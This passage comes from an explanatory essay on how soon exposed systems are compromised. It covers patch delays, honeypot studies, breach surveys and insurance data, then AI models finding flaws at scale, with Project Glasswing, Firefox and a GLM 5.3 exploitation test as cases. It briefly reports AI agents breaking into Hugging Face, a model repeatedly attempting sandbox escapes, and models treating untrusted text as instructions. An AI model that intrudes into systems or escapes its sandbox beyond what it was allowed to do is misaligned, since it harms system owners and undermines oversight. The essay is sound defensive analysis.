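
The sample is small and old, and the average may be quite different today, but it shows that a record of first exploitation can be far off. If investigators had dated each of those attacks to the day the flaw became public, they would have put the time to exploit at zero, when the attacks had begun an average of 312 days before disclosure. The search could also identify only flaws that later became known, so attacks using flaws known only to the attacker would not appear in it or in any of the catalogues.

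Bilge and Dumitraş also found that the volume of attacks increased by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. This fits the SharePoint case, in which more groups joined in once the flaw was public. Before disclosure, the few attackers who know of a flaw have good reason to use it sparingly, since each use may reveal it. Afterwards, anyone can try it on any unpatched machine. A zero-day is therefore much more dangerous to most owners after disclosure than before, although this may not be true for someone a government's hackers have targeted.

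### How long owners take to patch

The usual defence at that stage is to install patches promptly, but many organisations don't manage it. Verizon's annual data breach report found that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Organisations also had nearly 50 percent more of these flaws to patch in 2025 than in 2024.

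*The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), on xm4ch1ne's personal page, collects figures from Edgescan, a security testing company, on how long organisations take to fix serious flaws in web applications. The average was 55 days in 2025 and between about 48 and 76 days in the other years since 2018. The page plots these averages against Mandiant's figures for time to exploit, which have fallen, and dates the attackers' advantage from around 2020, when the two lines crossed.

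That crossing means less than it seems to, because Edgescan's average covers serious flaws in general, most of which probably never face an attack, while Mandiant's covers only exploited ones. An organisation that fixes exploited flaws in three days and the rest in sixty will have a high average even though it handles the urgent cases quickly. CISA now recommends a similar approach to US federal agencies. Its directive BOD 26-04 bases deadlines on risk, and they can be as short as three days where, for example, attackers are already using a flaw or the affected system is open to the public. Verizon's 26 percent is more worrying, because it concerns the flaws that an organisation should fix first.

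VulnCheck's breakdown allows a rough estimate of how much quicker patching helps. If a patch were available on the day each CVE appeared, an owner who installed every patch that day would have been ahead of the first evidence of exploitation for about 77 percent of the flaws added in early 2026. A month's delay lowers this to 61 percent, and a year's delay to 30 percent. The true figures are lower, because attacks begin before anyone reports them.

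A system that is patched late may still escape compromise, because attackers have to reach it before the patch does. A simple model, with round numbers chosen for illustration, combines the timing of attacks and patches. Suppose that each year attackers begin using one flaw in the software that a system exposes, seven days before the patch comes out. Each day that the system has such a flaw unpatched, it has a 0.1 percent chance of compromise.

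| Owner installs the patch after | Days exposed per year | Chance of compromise within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10 | 10% |
| 55 days | 62 | 46% |

An owner who never patches is much worse off, because old flaws stay open as new ones appear. The chance of compromise is about 31 percent in the first year and nearly 90 percent by the end of the third. The model probably overestimates the risk in the seven days before the patch, when few attackers know about the flaw. Even with that overestimate, faster patching removes most of the risk.

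But even for an owner who patches in three days, each new flaw that attackers use adds a few days of danger, so the accumulated hazard keeps growing.

Patching does not stop intruders who get in without exploiting a software flaw. Exploits were the most common way in, but they accounted for only 32 percent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). In 43.9 percent of the incidents that Rapid7 investigated that year, the intruders used valid accounts on which multi-factor authentication, a second check besides the password, was missing or lax.

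The figure of one exploited flaw a year is also far too high for some systems and far too low for others. The 884 flaws that VulnCheck added in 2025 were in 672 products, a small fraction of all the software in use. In the first half of 2026, a third of the flaws it added were in content management systems, the programs that run many websites, and most of those were in WordPress plugins. Firewalls, VPN servers and other devices at the edge of a network also appeared often. Someone who runs a website with thirty plugins may face several such flaws a year, while someone who runs a small server program that attackers have ignored may go decades without one.

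## How often exposed systems are attacked and breached

Catalogues of exploited flaws show which programs attackers target, but not how often attackers reach a particular machine. Researchers measure that with honeypots, which are decoy machines placed on the internet to record every connection. No customer or employee has a reason to contact a decoy, so any connection is suspect.

### How soon strangers arrive

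Strangers find newly exposed systems quickly. APNIC's *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026) describes a decoy at the University of Dhaka that received its first scan within an hour. According to ITPro's *Security researchers set up an API honeypot to dupe hackers*, strangers took an average of 29 seconds to find one security firm's decoy web services, which had no domain names. Finding exposed systems takes little skill because IPv4, the older type of internet address, has only about 3.7 billion usable values, and a scanner can try them all. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scan, run in October 2025 to look for medical systems.

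Most of this attention is harmless. The Dhaka decoy logged 63,247 contacts from 4,262 addresses in 12 days. APNIC calls them all attacks, but at most 14 of those addresses tried to download malware. *Cloud Watching* (Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues, 2023) counts visitors as attackers only if they try to log in, bypass the login or change something on the machine. In that study, 75 percent of the messages to the decoys' standard web port carried no exploit, and 24 percent of the traffic to SSH, a service for controlling a computer remotely, involved no attempt to log in. This definition leaves out anyone who only looked around and came back later to attack.

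Automatic labels can also inflate attack counts. The security firm OffSeq ran decoys whose software attached a CVE number to 5.4 million events in 27 days of June and July 2026. Many of these events were only connections or password guesses. The log could list someone who merely connected to the decoys' remote desktop service as exploiting BlueKeep, a well-known Windows flaw.

Attempts to use real exploits usually come later. Trustwave, another security company, spent six months running decoys that imitated five kinds of business appliance. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that attackers tried to exploit one new flaw six days after somebody published exploit code for it, and another after 17 days. Attacks made up 19 percent of the web traffic to the decoys, and nearly all of them came from three botnets, which are networks of hijacked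 machines.

### Some services get no visitors at all

Brüggemann's team ran a decoy for nine months that offered three kinds of medical service. Scanners looked for DICOM, which hospitals use to store and send X-rays and other images, between 4 and 22 times a day. Nobody contacted any of the 14 FHIR and three HL7 services, which carry patient records, although HL7 is the most widely used standard for sending data within hospitals. The team also found 903 real, reachable HL7 services with authentication flaws. The decoy did not pretend to belong to a hospital, so it could detect broad scans but not attacks aimed at a particular hospital.

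Newer services, such as AI servers, already attract probes. For *OllamaDrama* (2026), Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis set up four decoys imitating Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer. By default, Ollama accepts commands from anyone who can reach it. The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses in 84 days. The typical address sent two or three requests, mostly to find out what the machine was and which models it had, but one sent 63,690. A few visitors tried to run their own commands or install cryptocurrency miners. *InferD* (2026) describes similar traffic to a decoy AI server over eight weeks. The first probes arrived within hours, and many sources sent only one request.

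How often a system is attacked also depends on the history of its IP address. Izhikevich and colleagues found that attackers sent seven times as many exploits to addresses that had once hosted a service listed by Shodan or Censys, two search engines for connected devices. Someone who rents a cloud server may therefore be attacked more because of a service that a previous tenant ran at the same address.

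### Decoys with weak passwords

For *Observing Attacks Against Hundreds of Exposed Services in Public Clouds*, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, set up 320 decoy machines in July and August 2021. It gave each one a few accounts with weak passwords, such as "admin" for the user "admin". Whenever an attacker logged in, Unit 42 counted a compromise and reset the machine. Attackers got into 80 percent of the decoys within 24 hours and all of them within a week.

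| Service | Purpose | Average time to first break-in |
|---|---|---|
| SSH | Remote control by typed commands | 3 hours |
| Postgres | Database | 9 hours |
| RDP | Remote control of a Windows desktop | 11 hours |
| Samba | File sharing | 41 hours |

Unit 42 concludes that attackers need only minutes to find and compromise a "misconfigured or vulnerable service". The experiment supports this only for guessable passwords, and it didn't test software flaws. It provides almost no evidence about a maintained server that has a strong password or doesn't accept passwords, because guesses like "admin" fail there no matter how often they are repeated. The experiment measured how long it takes for someone to try an attack that is bound to work, but an owner also needs to know whether such an attack exists for their machine.

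Decoys can understate other risks because they have no staff to deceive, install no suppliers' updates and hold nothing worth stealing. They therefore rarely attract attackers who choose their victims in advance.

Munteanu, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2025), in *Catch-22*, looked for break-ins on real SSH servers. Intruders often install their own key on a server so that they can return. A server asks a client to prove it holds a key only if that key is installed, so the researchers could offer known attackers' keys and see which servers asked for proof, without logging in. *Catch-22* reports 21,700 hits on about 16,000 distinct servers from scans between April and August 2024. The real number of compromised servers must be higher, because the method misses intruders whose keys the researchers didn't have.

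### What the British government's survey counts

The most useful regular figures for organisations come from DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Interviewers questioned a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses and 1,085 charities, mostly by telephone, between August and December 2025. The survey excludes sole traders, businesses with no online presence, and public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities.

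The survey found that 43 percent of businesses had experienced a "breach or attack" in the previous 12 months. This category includes phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages, even if nobody fell for them, so newspapers are wrong when they shorten it to "breached". Of the affected businesses, 51 percent had experienced only phishing, which means about 21 percent of all businesses reported any other kind of breach or attack. The median cost of a business's most disruptive incident was zero.

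The survey counts crimes separately, using the Computer Misuse Act and the Home Office's rules. By that count, 19 percent of businesses were victims of cyber crime, again mostly phishing. Only 3 percent experienced any other kind of cyber crime, and 1 percent reported a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up data or threaten to publish it unless the victim pays.

These figures cover only what somebody noticed and was willing to tell an interviewer. A spy who copied files unnoticed would not appear in them. The 3 percent is therefore probably too low an estimate of serious break-ins, though the 43 percent is far too high.

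### Insurance claims

Insurers track cyber incidents because they pay the claims. They usually measure frequency as the number of claims per policy, as Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines it. One of the larger public data series on claims comes from Coalition, which insures more than 100,000 organisations in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany.

Coalition's figures for 2025 imply about 1.5 cyber insurance claims per 100 policies. Business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a work email account, led to 0.47 claims per 100 policies and made up 31 percent of all claims, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. Insurance Times' *The data suggests a turning point in the economics of ransomware* (2026) reports that claim frequency had risen by 3 percent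 since 2024, while the average loss had fallen by 19 percent to £87,000.

An insurance claim is better evidence of real harm than a survey answer, but it doesn't always involve a software flaw. Email compromise and payments sent to a fraudster's account made up 58 percent of Coalition's claims. Everything else, including ransomware, came to about 0.6 claims per 100 policies. The count excludes intrusions that nobody discovered, losses the policy didn't cover and losses too small to be worth claiming. It also covers only organisations that bought this insurance and that Coalition agreed to insure, which may be more careful than others.

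### From one year to thirty

The survival formula can turn an annual rate into a long-term forecast if the hazard is constant over time and the same for every organisation.

| Event and yearly rate | Chance of none in 10 years | Chance of none in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack, 43% (UK) | 0.4% | 1 in 21 million |
| Any cyber crime, 19% (UK) | 12% | 0.2% |
| Cyber crime other than phishing, 3% (UK) | 74% | 40% |
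| Insurance claim, 1.5% (Coalition) | 86% | 64% |

Hardly any business could expect to go thirty years without an attack, but a large minority would go that long without a claim. Over such a period, even rounding the annual claim rate to 3 percent matters. If the true rate is 2.5 percent, the chance of thirty years without a claim is 47 percent, and if it is 3.5 percent, the chance is 34 percent.

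Neither assumption is realistic. The same organisations tend to suffer repeatedly. Among businesses that were victims of cyber crime, the median number of crimes in the year was three but the mean was 19. If a tenth of businesses faced a 30 percent chance each year of a crime other than phishing, and the rest faced no risk, the yearly rate would still be 3 percent. But 90 percent of businesses would go thirty years without such a crime, rather than the 40 percent expected if every business faced the same risk. The real figure is presumably between the two.

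The risk also changes over time. The share of UK businesses reporting a breach or attack fell from 50 percent in 2023/24 to 43 percent a year later. According to Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026), claim frequency in Europe and Britain fell to a five-year low among mid-size and large businesses but rose sharply among smaller ones. A business's risk may also fall after an incident, since 61 percent of affected UK businesses took some action to prevent another. These changes make the 2025 rate an unreliable basis for estimating the rate in 2055.

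### Whether more exposure brings more breaches

Large organisations are compromised more often than small ones, as expected if a larger attack surface leads to more compromises. DSIT and the Home Office found that 48 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees were victims of cyber crime in the year, compared with 17 percent of those with fewer than ten.

The increase is much smaller than the difference in size would suggest. The large businesses have at least 27 times as many employees as the very small firms. If every group of nine employees independently faced the same 17 percent risk as a very small firm, more than 99 percent of large businesses would have been victims. Better defences may explain part of the gap, since 76 percent of large businesses had a formal plan for dealing with incidents, compared with 21 percent of the smallest. Coalition (2026) likewise says that larger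 organisations have a "massive attack surface" but more resources to contain threats. Large firms also hold more money and may be better at noticing crimes, so some of their higher rate may be unrelated to exposure. Since most of these crimes are phishing, the number of employees with an email address may matter more than the number of servers.

Coalition made a more direct comparison in 2024, when it reported that policyholders with an internet-exposed Cisco ASA firewall had been nearly five times as likely as others to make a claim in 2023. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the firewall may not have caused all of it. Its owners may be bigger organizations, or slower to replace old equipment. Coalition also uses its claims report to promote its own "Active Insurance" over traditional policies, and it benefits if customers believe that an insurer should monitor their systems.

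Even taken at face value, the comparison shows that what an organisation exposes matters, but not that the number of exposed services matters by itself. The 17 FHIR and HL7 services on the medical decoy added to its attack surface but drew no visitors in nine months. Making a service slightly harder to reach may not help either. Unit 42 blocked between 600 and 3,000 known scanner addresses on 48 of its decoys and saw no significant drop in attacks, because most attackers' addresses appeared on only one day.

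In the UK survey, 63 percent of information and communication businesses reported a breach or attack, about the same as the 69 percent a year earlier, but the share that were victims of cyber crime fell from 43 to 22 percent. One year's change in one sector could easily be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if defences had improved while attackers kept trying.

### Why careless people often escape

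Millions of people use bad passwords and come to no harm. If attackers always found the weakest point, this would be hard to explain. Florêncio and Herley offered an explanation in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which is that criminals who attack people in bulk have to make a profit on average. An attack on N people is worthwhile only if

(1 − f) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) > C

where f is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud, pᵢ is the chance that the attack works on person i, Gᵢ is the gain if it does, and C is the cost of attacking all N.

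If a woman protects $100 in a bank account with her dog's name, an attacker still has to find her among all the other customers. Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1 percent of customers use their dog's name as a password, that a script can discover the dog's name for 1 percent, and that it can discover the bank username for 1 percent. Only one customer in a million meets all three conditions. If a hundred criminals try the same attack, they all get into the same account and share the $100. Each earns an average of $1 for researching a million people, so nobody bothers, and the woman is safe because other people chose better passwords.

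*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) describes the attacker's problem as finding profitable victims. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and a criminal breaks even only if one attack in 20 succeeds, he needs some visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Access is also hard to turn into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, and a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

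Attackers who exploit software flaws seem to limit their effort in a similar way. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, assumes that developing an exploit takes a lot of initial work. It predicts that mass attackers will usually exploit only one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Records of real mass attacks supported these predictions.

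The argument weakens as attacks get cheaper. Trying "admin" on every SSH server costs almost nothing and needs no research, so other people's good passwords do not protect an owner who uses "admin", as Unit 42's decoys showed. Automation could also lower the cost of attacks that used to need individual attention. If software could research a million bank customers for less than a dollar, the dog's-name attack would be profitable. More competition would then reduce each criminal's share, but the victim would still lose the $100. Herley replies that the cost is never zero, and that if it were, attackers would already be hitting every target continuously.

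Ransomware has also made it easier to profit from a break-in, because the victim pays the criminal directly. Initial demands on Coalition's customers averaged more than £1 million in 2025. But 86 percent of those targeted paid nothing, so criminals still have to choose victims with some care.

None of this protects someone whom a government wants to attack. A state may want to steal a secret or break a machine rather than make money, and it may care about only one target. Herley deliberately limits his argument to crime for profit, and Florêncio and Herley accept that a person whom an attacker specifically targets "can indeed afford to neglect no defense".

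### Stuxnet and the limits of disconnection

Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, but the worm could travel on USB sticks. It used a flaw in Windows that ran its code as soon as somebody opened the stick's folder. Analysts at the security company Symantec traced the recorded infections back to five organisations in Iran, and investigators generally think that contractors unknowingly carried the worm into the plant.

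Once inside the plant, Stuxnet looked for the Siemens software that engineers used to program the controllers. It then made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. Researchers widely attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

Stuxnet could reach Iran's Natanz enrichment plant because the plant accepted files and equipment from people whose own computers were open to attack. Disconnecting the plant from the internet kept out the casual scanners who find a decoy computer within minutes, but not an attacker prepared to go through its suppliers. Stuxnet also infected tens of thousands of computers elsewhere but did little damage to them, because it was designed to sabotage one particular arrangement of machinery.

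Stuxnet proves that isolation can fail, but a single case can't show how often it does. Nobody outside the agencies concerned knows how many isolated plants attackers have tried and failed to enter. Stuxnet's makers used several zero-days on one plant, and few plant owners have an enemy who would commit such resources to attacking them.

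## What happened when AI began to find flaws at scale

When Stuxnet's makers attacked Natanz, few people had the skill to find even one zero-day. By 2026 AI models could find flaws in large numbers, and both attackers and defenders could use these models. If the two sides speed up equally, each side's odds of finding a given flaw first stay the same, as in Anderson's symmetry result. Whether compromise becomes more likely therefore depends on which side gains more from the models, which side gets them first, and how quickly fixes reach users.

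A head start alone can change the outcome. In the race model, a system with ten flaws had a 0.1 percent chance of escaping compromise when attackers and defenders were equally fast. If defenders have a new tool to themselves for long enough to remove nine of the ten flaws, that chance rises to 50 percent.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave some defenders a head start of this kind. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better than earlier ones at finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. Anthropic did not release it to the public but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April, to search their own software and open-source software for flaws. The twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, included Microsoft, Apple and Google, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security companies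 Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Many partners had already been using the model in March. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, which it did not name.

Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia from all its models. Independent researchers who search other companies' software had no access to Mythos either. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used these differences in access as a natural experiment, although Anthropic had not chosen the firms at random. He counted the flaws published each month from October 2025 to September 2026 in the products of the 13 Glasswing firms and 267 Chinese firms.

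Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 percent, or 36 extra flaws per firm per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those with above-average potential for damage, rose by about 150 percent. AI finds memory-safety errors most easily, because a crash confirms them, and disclosures of these roughly doubled. Disclosures of other kinds of flaw rose at least as much, including flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks.

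The size of the effect varies a good deal with the method:

| Comparison | Change in Glasswing firms' disclosures |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms, main estimate | +120% |
| Chinese firms, giving more weight to firms with many flaws | +211% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | about +90% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026 | +40% |
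| Chinese firms, pretending the launch was a year earlier | −3% |

The last row is a check that the method doesn't find an effect where there was none. Adding Russian firms made no difference, because nine of them published only ten flaws in total over the whole period.

Chinese firms also could not use Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Anthropic released in February 2026, so some of the 120 percent may be due to that model. The 63 percent figure accounts for this, but it may be too low because Mythos was already in use in March. The 40 percent figure covers only the first two months after the launch, when the effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller than it later became. Mosk ended the 40 percent comparison in May because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June. Oracle, one of the 26, published about 28 flaws a month before the launch and about 719 a month from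 June to September.

A change in Chinese policy could also have produced a misleading result, since Chinese law controls how companies disclose flaws. Mosk found no sign of tighter control. After the launch, Chinese firms disclosed more flaws in their own products, and more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products.

The best evidence that Mythos led to new discoveries comes from the firms' own security teams. The flaws credited to those teams rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32. Outside researchers turned to other companies' code. A researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached software that Mythos never searched, though part of the 57 percent fall may continue a trend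 from before the launch.

### Whether repairs kept up

Attackers can still find a flaw that a software maker has found but not fixed. Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software makers, to check how quickly flaws were fixed. The Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix the flaws it reported, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributors still took a median of one day to pass other people's fixes on to their users.

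These records include only flaws that makers eventually fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, whereas Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. He concludes that fixing flaws may become harder than finding them. He also could not observe when users installed the fixes, so the study measures only what makers did, not how many computers became safer.

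### Why the share of exploited flaws fell

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' newly published flaws within a month. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. However, Mosk found no significant change in the number of exploited flaws. The firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

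The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall because the total grows. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws, the share is 1.4 percent. If the firms then publish 2,800 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share is 0.5 percent, but customers face as many exploited flaws as before. Mosk himself attributes the decline to dilution, and calls it "suggestive rather than established".

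Most of the decline was in zero-days, whose share fell by about 70 percent relative to Chinese firms and 60 percent relative to the large firms outside China. Makers often learn of a zero-day because somebody has detected an attack. A model can find flaws by searching code, without any attack, so adding many such flaws lowers the share of zero-days even if their number stays the same. If defenders were removing flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of zero-days should fall too, and so far it hasn't. Mosk points out that attackers had probably developed most of those months' zero-days before the launch. The firms also had only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect.

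The count of exploited flaws is uncertain. Mosk estimates that exploitation within three months fell by about a third, but his margin of error runs from a 68 percent fall to a 38 percent rise. The estimate depends on flaws published in April and May 2026, the only months after the launch that he could use. It counts only attacks that became public, some of which the Glasswing firms' own staff detected.

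The result still offers some reassurance about publishing flaws in bulk, which Rescorla had worried would help attackers more than defenders. Attackers don't seem to have used the extra flaws in the first three months, even though the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in proportion to disclosures, and EPSS rated the new flaws no less likely to be exploited than earlier ones. This may be because attackers can work on only so many flaws at once, a limit that automation could remove.

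### Hundreds of flaws in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found roughly 310 of the 423, including 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. One of the bugs was 15 years old and another was 20, and years of automated testing and expert review had missed both.

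These numbers count against Robert Graham's view that intensive searching had already made flaws sparse in major browsers. However, the total of 423 is not a count of ways to take over a computer. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws that Mythos found in Firefox 150 as high severity, but it bases that rating on symptoms such as memory errors and generally doesn't build an exploit to check whether a flaw can be used in an attack. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla saw in its logs that the model repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a method that outside researchers had used in earlier years. It failed each time because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser instead of fixing the bugs one by one.

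Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published on 21 April, concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. It argued that there is a limit to how complicated Firefox's bugs can be, because people designed the browser in modules that other people could understand. It said that Mythos had found no bug that a top human researcher could not have found. Machines had previously missed bugs that a patient expert could find, which favoured attackers, who could spend months of costly work on a single one. If machines can find all the bugs that people can, defenders can find them cheaply too.

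Mozilla was more cautious in May, when it wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed another 167 flaws, of which Mozilla's team had reported 102, the AI developer OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). In November, OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Cyber had identified 81 previously undisclosed flaws in the browser, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

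Comparing 423 with 167 doesn't show that the supply of flaws is running out, because the first figure covers a month of releases and the second a single release. Mozilla also now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug its staff find, where it used to group them. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) warns that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since software makers don't have to assign CVE numbers to flaws they find themselves.

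The continuing finds don't prove that the supply of flaws is endless either, because the models improved between April and November and Mozilla's developers added new code. To find out, somebody would have to date each flaw, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD, and see whether equally thorough searches find fewer and fewer flaws in the code that existed in April. Comparing two models' finds won't give an easy estimate of the total, because Mozilla fixes the flaws one model reports before the next model searches, so the two have little chance to find the same ones.

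### From a published fix to an attack

Fixing a flaw in open-source software briefly endangers users who have not yet installed the update, because anyone can read the change in the code. In autumn 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3, an open model, could exploit this in Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In a prepared laboratory environment, the researchers broke into six versions by combining several flaws, one of them previously unknown. Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours to develop, and some trials cost about $1,000 in computing, according to Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* (2026).

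At that speed, an owner who installs updates after three days may already be too late. To shorten the gap, Mozilla has released new versions more often since September. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that it also plans to release certain fixes for different layers of defence at different times, so that attackers who work out one flaw from its fix will have fewer clues to the second flaw they need. Mozilla already keeps some of its tests secret until users have the fix, because a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw.

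The Epoch AI test also suggests that a head start may not last long. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, judged in 2026 that the best Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. Project Glasswing was about six months old when the trials took place. GLM 5.3 may have been less capable than Mythos, but it didn't need to match it, because Mozilla's published fixes indicated where the flaws were.

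### Tests of automated attack

Finding a flaw is one part of a break-in, and researchers have also tested models on the other parts. The UK institute built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, from first reconnaissance to full control. Mythos completed all 32 in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them.

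Mosk, who summarises these results, notes that the simulated networks had no active defenders. In Lohn's model of layered defences, every attacker who keeps trying gets in if nobody is watching, so the test left out one of the defender's main advantages. Ten attempts are also too few to establish a success rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

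DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested the defensive use of similar technology. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that in the August 2025 final, automated systems built by seven teams found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. The organisers had planted flaws in real programs for the contest, which made it possible to score the teams, but the total does not measure how many flaws ordinary code contains.

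AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, have also attacked systems outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents whose hacking skills OpenAI had been testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion is stronger evidence than a simulation that automated attackers can compromise a working business, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often they would succeed against others.

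### Whether attackers or defenders gain

The economist Robin Hanson expects several bad years. In Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Hackastrophe*, written a few weeks after the Mythos announcement, he argues as follows:

1. Programmers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software, but companies in a hurry to sell their products have mostly not done so.
2. These products have survived because finding and exploiting their flaws took people a lot of work.
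3. AI removes that protection, and within a year or two many companies will have models that can do this work.
4. The same models can help to fix flaws, but security experts tell Hanson that flaws are much easier to find and use than to patch.
5. Replacing weak software takes years, partly because there is little secure software from which AI can learn to write more.

He concludes that attackers may soon have a few years in which they can cheaply break into most software, and that companies will respond by withdrawing products and removing features. One reader replied that AI can also watch huge volumes of network traffic and stop intruders before they do serious damage. Another said that his firm was setting computers aside offline in case every machine connected to the internet became unusable for months.

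The evidence on Hanson's fourth step is mixed. Mozilla fixed more than 400 flaws in a month, which suggests that a well-staffed maker can keep up, but Anthropic's 10,000 mostly undisclosed flaws suggest a backlog even among large companies. His fifth step may be too pessimistic. Google's experience with Android suggests that a maker can greatly improve a product without replacing most of its old code. As Florêncio and Herley argued, criminals also still need victims who are worth the trouble, although cheaper attacks make more victims worthwhile.

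In October 2025, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warned that owners can no longer count on having time to patch after a flaw becomes public. They gave examples of criminals who were already using AI, including one who had automated an entire extortion campaign. But they also imagined makers automatically searching for and fixing flaws before each release, and owners patching products themselves without waiting for the maker. Those owners would have to make sure their patches worked, and it is unclear who would be liable if a patch failed. They described all of this as speculation.

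Hanson's bad years and Mozilla's hopeful future could both happen, one after the other. Anderson imagines a system with a million obscure bugs, in which an attacker searches for 1,000 hours and defenders search for a million hours. The table gives the average results at the end of the search if AI speeds up both sides by the same factor and they search independently.

| Speed of both sides | Bugs the attacker finds | Of these, bugs the defenders have missed |
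|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times | 100 | 90 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 368 |
| 10,000 times | 9,950 | fewer than 1 |

At first, faster searching gives the attacker many more usable bugs, and it helps the defenders only once they have found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar reversal in their models. The table leaves out bugs the attacker uses before the defenders catch up, and those could be enough to compromise the system. It also assumes that defenders fix each bug immediately and add no new ones.

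The reversal depends on the defenders putting in much more effort than the attacker. If the defenders in the last row had searched only as long as the attacker, he would have about 9,850 usable bugs left. Mozilla and Microsoft can make the extra effort, but a volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings cannot. The Glasswing firms are among the world's best-equipped software makers, so their results are probably a better guide to well-defended software than to a neglected WordPress plugin.

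New code could also prevent the reversal. Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote to its April statement that AI-written programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and that their bugs may then grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Hard-to-find flaws would then continue to appear, and the accumulated hazard would keep growing even for a maker that had fixed every flaw in its old code.

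## Attacks on AI models through their inputs

The AI models that search code for flaws are also software that strangers can reach. Anyone with an account can send text to a public model, and an AI agent that reads email or web pages takes in text from strangers. Attackers can target the ordinary software around the model or the model itself, which may treat anything it reads as an instruction.

### The software around the model

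A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. A server program loads the weights and passes users' text to the model. If the model works as an agent, other programs let it search the web, run code or send messages. All of these programs can have ordinary flaws, so the argument from attack surface and time applies to them unchanged. Visitors to the decoy Ollama servers tried to run their own commands there, and in July 2026 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores other people's models.

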